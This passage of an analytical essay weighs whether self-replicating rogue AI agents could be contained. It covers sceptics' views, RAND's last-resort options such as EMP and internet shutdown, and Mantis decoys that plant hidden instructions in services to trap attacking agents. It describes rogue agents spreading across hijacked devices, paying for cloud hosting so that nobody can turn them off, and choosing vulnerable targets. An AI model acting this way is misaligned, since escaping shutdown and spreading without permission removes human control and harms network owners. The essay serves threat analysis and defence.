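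### What the sceptics said

Within days of Amodei's essay, Sabin (2026) collected reactions from security specialists in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless plots if they don't have to show how those plots could become real. The criticism was fair, because the essay gave few specifics. A month later, Zhou and Freeman supplied some with their experiments on cheap devices, though they still had no complete rogue replicator.

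Numa Dhamani of iVerify, which makes security software for phones, said taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. She added that a more useful question is what "take over" means in practice. If it means controlling every network, she is surely right. But Mirai cut off access to Twitter and Netflix by attacking a single company, without controlling either service.

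Different networks also run some of the same software. Sabin mentions a worm that researchers at the company Calif built with help from AI. It could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel similarly said that agents could have a global effect by compromising a few widely used software providers.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made the most detailed argument that AI agents would be easier to stop than a botnet. A botnet costs little to run once it has infected its devices, but a swarm of agents needs a model and somewhere to run it. Lee argues that this gives defenders a means of control they never had over a botnet. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company can monitor it and cut it off, and if it uses an open-weight model, the attackers have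 to pay for the computing.

The first half of Lee's argument is strong, but it depends on the company noticing, and OpenAI took nine days to notice in July. The second half applies only to attackers who pay, and some criminals already use other people's exposed models instead. Attackers who steal computing power are still limited by the scarcity of suitable machines, but no company controls their access.

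John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that he would take the danger more seriously if there were even theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Air and colleagues had published such evidence in May, though only for deliberately vulnerable servers. Thickstun's stronger objection is that the smartest models need huge amounts of hardware and few places in the world can host them. If each copy needs 32 H100s, all the AI chips in the world could run fewer than 500,000 copies, and most of those chips belong to companies that guard them. So a swarm of frontier models would be small or would need a large data centre, while the models that can spread widely are much weaker.

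Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, imagined an agent arranging to run on a cloud company's hardware. He told Ortutay that there would then be nobody to turn it off, because the agent would be paying for the service itself or the person paying wouldn't know it was there. This is too strong, because although the original developer could no longer turn the agent off, the cloud company could if it found out.

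Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought Zhou and Freeman's experiments had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), he says that running a small model on cheap TVs is not a security crisis. That is true, but Zhou and Freeman were mostly writing about what might happen within months. Martin's remark is a good reason not to panic now, though it is little help in predicting how hard a finished AI worm would be to remove.

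Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful. But many of the others quoted here also work for companies that sell security products or training, and they are on both sides of the disagreement, so we can't tell from these incentives who is right.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a middle position. She thought it reasonable to consider that AI models might spread by themselves, given the incidents of the previous three months, but warned against treating the scenario as a prediction. The likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed", she said. Her view fits the evidence but doesn't settle how much to spend on preparing.

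### Rohlf on money, arrests and the decline of worms

Some of the best arguments on both sides come from Rohlf's sceptical 2024 essay. He thought an agent could cover its costs by writing, coding or filling in surveys for pennies at a time, all day and on a large scale. Crime pays much better, though Rohlf's figure of about $5 million for the average ransomware payment in 2024 seems too high. The incident response company Coveware put the average at around half a million dollars in the second half of that year. Even one payment of that size would rent 29 to 57 H100s for a year.

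Rohlf also expected arrests to deter AI agents less than they deter people, writing that "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers". That makes agents harder to stop than botnets in one respect, but he concluded that relying on arrests to reduce cybercrime had never been a complete solution.

His more optimistic argument is historical. Large internet worms were common until the 2010s and then became rarer, though they are still possible. Software became harder to exploit, people installed patches faster, and machines on the internet became less alike. Defenders got better at detecting worms and redirecting them to sinkholes. The flaws that worms need also became more valuable, so people who had one preferred to use it quietly for spying rather than in a worm that would be noticed.

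AI could reverse part of this. If agents can find new flaws easily, using one up on a worm is less of a loss. The variety of machines on the internet also hinders an agent less if it can work out a different attack for each one. The other changes, especially faster patching, would still help defenders.

Rohlf also pointed out that an attacker usually can't examine a remote system closely enough to find new flaws in it. This limit still protects software that a company writes for its own use and keeps private. It gives much less protection to open-source programs, which an agent can download and study, or to systems with published flaws that nobody has fixed.

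### RAND's last resorts

If ordinary methods failed, a government might consider shutting down much of the world's infrastructure. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three methods that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

The most extreme option for stopping rogue AI agents is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and perhaps destroy the components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field tenfold, and data centres are often solidly built. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's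 land would take about 150 explosions. The explosions would wreck power grids, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

The second option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks someone could attempt in three ways:

- Routing: the largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that tell traffic where to go. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to act at once.
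- Domain names: 12 organisations run the root servers on which the internet's address book depends, and nine are American. If all of them shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an agent that had saved the numerical addresses could carry on.
- Physical connections: cutting the cables at the 10 to 20 largest internet exchanges, along with important undersea cables, would disrupt most traffic. There are over 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables, plus private links and satellites, so some traffic would find another route.

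None of these would remove any copies. People would also have to search for the copies without using the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to operate.

Vermeer's third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. Some, which he calls digital vermin, would spread everywhere and use up computing power to keep it from the rogue AI. Others would find the rogue AI and delete it. These could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to search for machines to run on, which might give them a decisive advantage. But a tool with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might also be hard to control.

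Programs that hunt rogue AI agents have a crude precedent in Welchia, a worm released in August 2003. It broke into Windows machines, deleted an earlier worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. It also generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, and administrators had to remove it too.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and advance planning matter more. He is considering an AI that threatens humanity, can survive without human maintenance and has spread around the world, so his conclusion doesn't mean that defenders would be helpless against something more like a botnet. He deliberately leaves out the local measures that defenders would try first against a weaker population of agents, such as cutting off part of a network or the power to a data centre.

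Drastic options such as a nuclear electromagnetic pulse or a long internet shutdown are most effective against agents too weak to justify them. Against a botnet-like population, a pulse would be absurd, and a long shutdown would almost certainly do more harm than the agents, even though it would stop many of them quite well. A model split across TV boxes in different homes would stop as soon as the boxes lost contact, and so would cameras that send queries to a model elsewhere. A strong model running on a single server could keep working and wait for the connection to return.

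RAND has also studied whether governments are ready to respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. In *Infinite Potential*, people playing senior US officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to know who was behind it. Hugging Face expelled its attackers without knowing who was behind the attack, but a government might mistake an attack by rogue agents for one by another country and retaliate.

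### Defenders have AI too

Rohlf expected AI to help defenders a lot and attackers only slightly, because it can find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Hugging Face's AI tools did flag the July intrusion, and in laboratory tests a defending agent with control of every machine kept the attacker out completely.

Not everyone can defend themselves this well. Ortutay reports that smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software. Many owners of TV boxes will never patch them.

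These unprotected machines matter more if attackers can recognise them. In the earlier example, each copy makes 0.23 new copies a day and 7% of copies disappear each day. If agents pick targets blindly and defenders protect a random 70% of suitable machines, 70% of the attempts fail. Each copy then makes only 0.07 new copies a day, just enough to replace those that disappear, so the population stops growing even though 30% of the machines are still vulnerable. Vaccines can stop a disease in the same way without reaching everybody.

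A rogue agent can choose its targets rather than attack at random, because a quick scan often reveals what software a machine runs and whether it is out of date. An agent that scans first can spend nearly all its time on vulnerable machines, so protecting some machines reduces the number it can use but barely slows its growth at first. Defenders could respond by making protected machines look vulnerable, which would waste the agent's time.

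### Identical copies, identical weaknesses

A trick that works on one copy of a model tends to work on the others. If the agents use an open-weight model, defenders can download it and test thousands of tricks in private before using one on the agents.

In 2024, Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese built Mantis, a system that sets up decoy services containing hidden instructions for AI attackers. Agents that attacked a decoy often followed the instructions, which could trap them in pointless work or even make them open their own machines to the defenders. Mantis worked in more than 95% of their tests. Newer models are probably harder to fool, and an agent's developer could train it to ignore such instructions.

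Even a modest number of these decoys might stop a population of agents whose attacks rarely succeed. If one in ten apparent targets is a decoy that disables 95% of the agents that attack it, an agent has a 9.5% chance of being disabled on each attempt. Agents that succeed in 6% of their attempts on real targets would produce, on average, less than one copy each before being disabled, so the population would shrink. At a 33% success rate, the population would keep growing.

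Botnets also consist of identical copies, but an operator can fix a shared flaw by sending out new code. A rogue agent could fix its harness the same way, or add a warning to its instructions, but a weakness in the model's weights is harder to repair. Retraining a model takes far more memory than running it, so a replica on a stack of TV boxes couldn't do it, though one with several GPUs might manage some retraining.

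The agents could also use different models, so that one trick would be less likely to catch them all. But a mixed population would have to find a suitable model for each machine, and some of those models would probably be worse at spreading. Copies of the same model can also behave differently if they have different notes and tasks, so defenders couldn't count on one trick to catch every copy. A trick that caught most of them could still make the population shrink.

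### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the disagreement becomes smaller once each person's assumptions are laid out:

| Who | The model | The computers | What defenders would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (2024) | Capable enough to earn money and hide | Mostly bought or rented | Find most of the hidden clusters |
| Amodei | More capable than the July agents | Unspecified | Prevent a takeover of the internet |
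| Zhou and Freeman | 30 billion parameters or fewer | Hijacked household devices | Stop the spread without a central off-switch |
| Lee | Commercial or open-weight | A company's service, or rented | Cut off access to the model or the computing |
| Thickstun | The smartest available | Large data centres | Guard the few places that can host it |
| Vermeer | A threat to humanity | Spread around the world | Contain it and remove every copy |

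Thickstun, Zhou and Freeman could all be right, since Thickstun is describing models that can't leave the data centre, while Zhou and Freeman are describing small models that might. They would disagree only about whether the small models could do serious harm. A model good enough to run a worm on TV boxes may be far too weak to take over anything, but it could still knock websites offline, as Mirai did with no intelligence.

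Lee and METR agree that rogue agents would need a lot of computing power. Lee thinks defenders could cut it off, while METR expects the agents to get it from too many places for that to work. They disagree partly about cloud companies, and better identity checks at those companies would make Lee's view more accurate. The checks would not affect agents running on stolen machines. How much computing power agents could get that way depends on how many GPU machines are both poorly defended and reachable, and nobody has a good count.

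Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different meanings of "stopping." Even if METR is right that most hidden clusters would be impractical to find, defenders might still keep the population of rogue agents small. Dhamani can be right that nobody will take over the whole internet even if an AI worm survives on it for years, as Conficker has. Someone who wants every copy gone should be more pessimistic than someone who wants to keep hospitals and power grids running.
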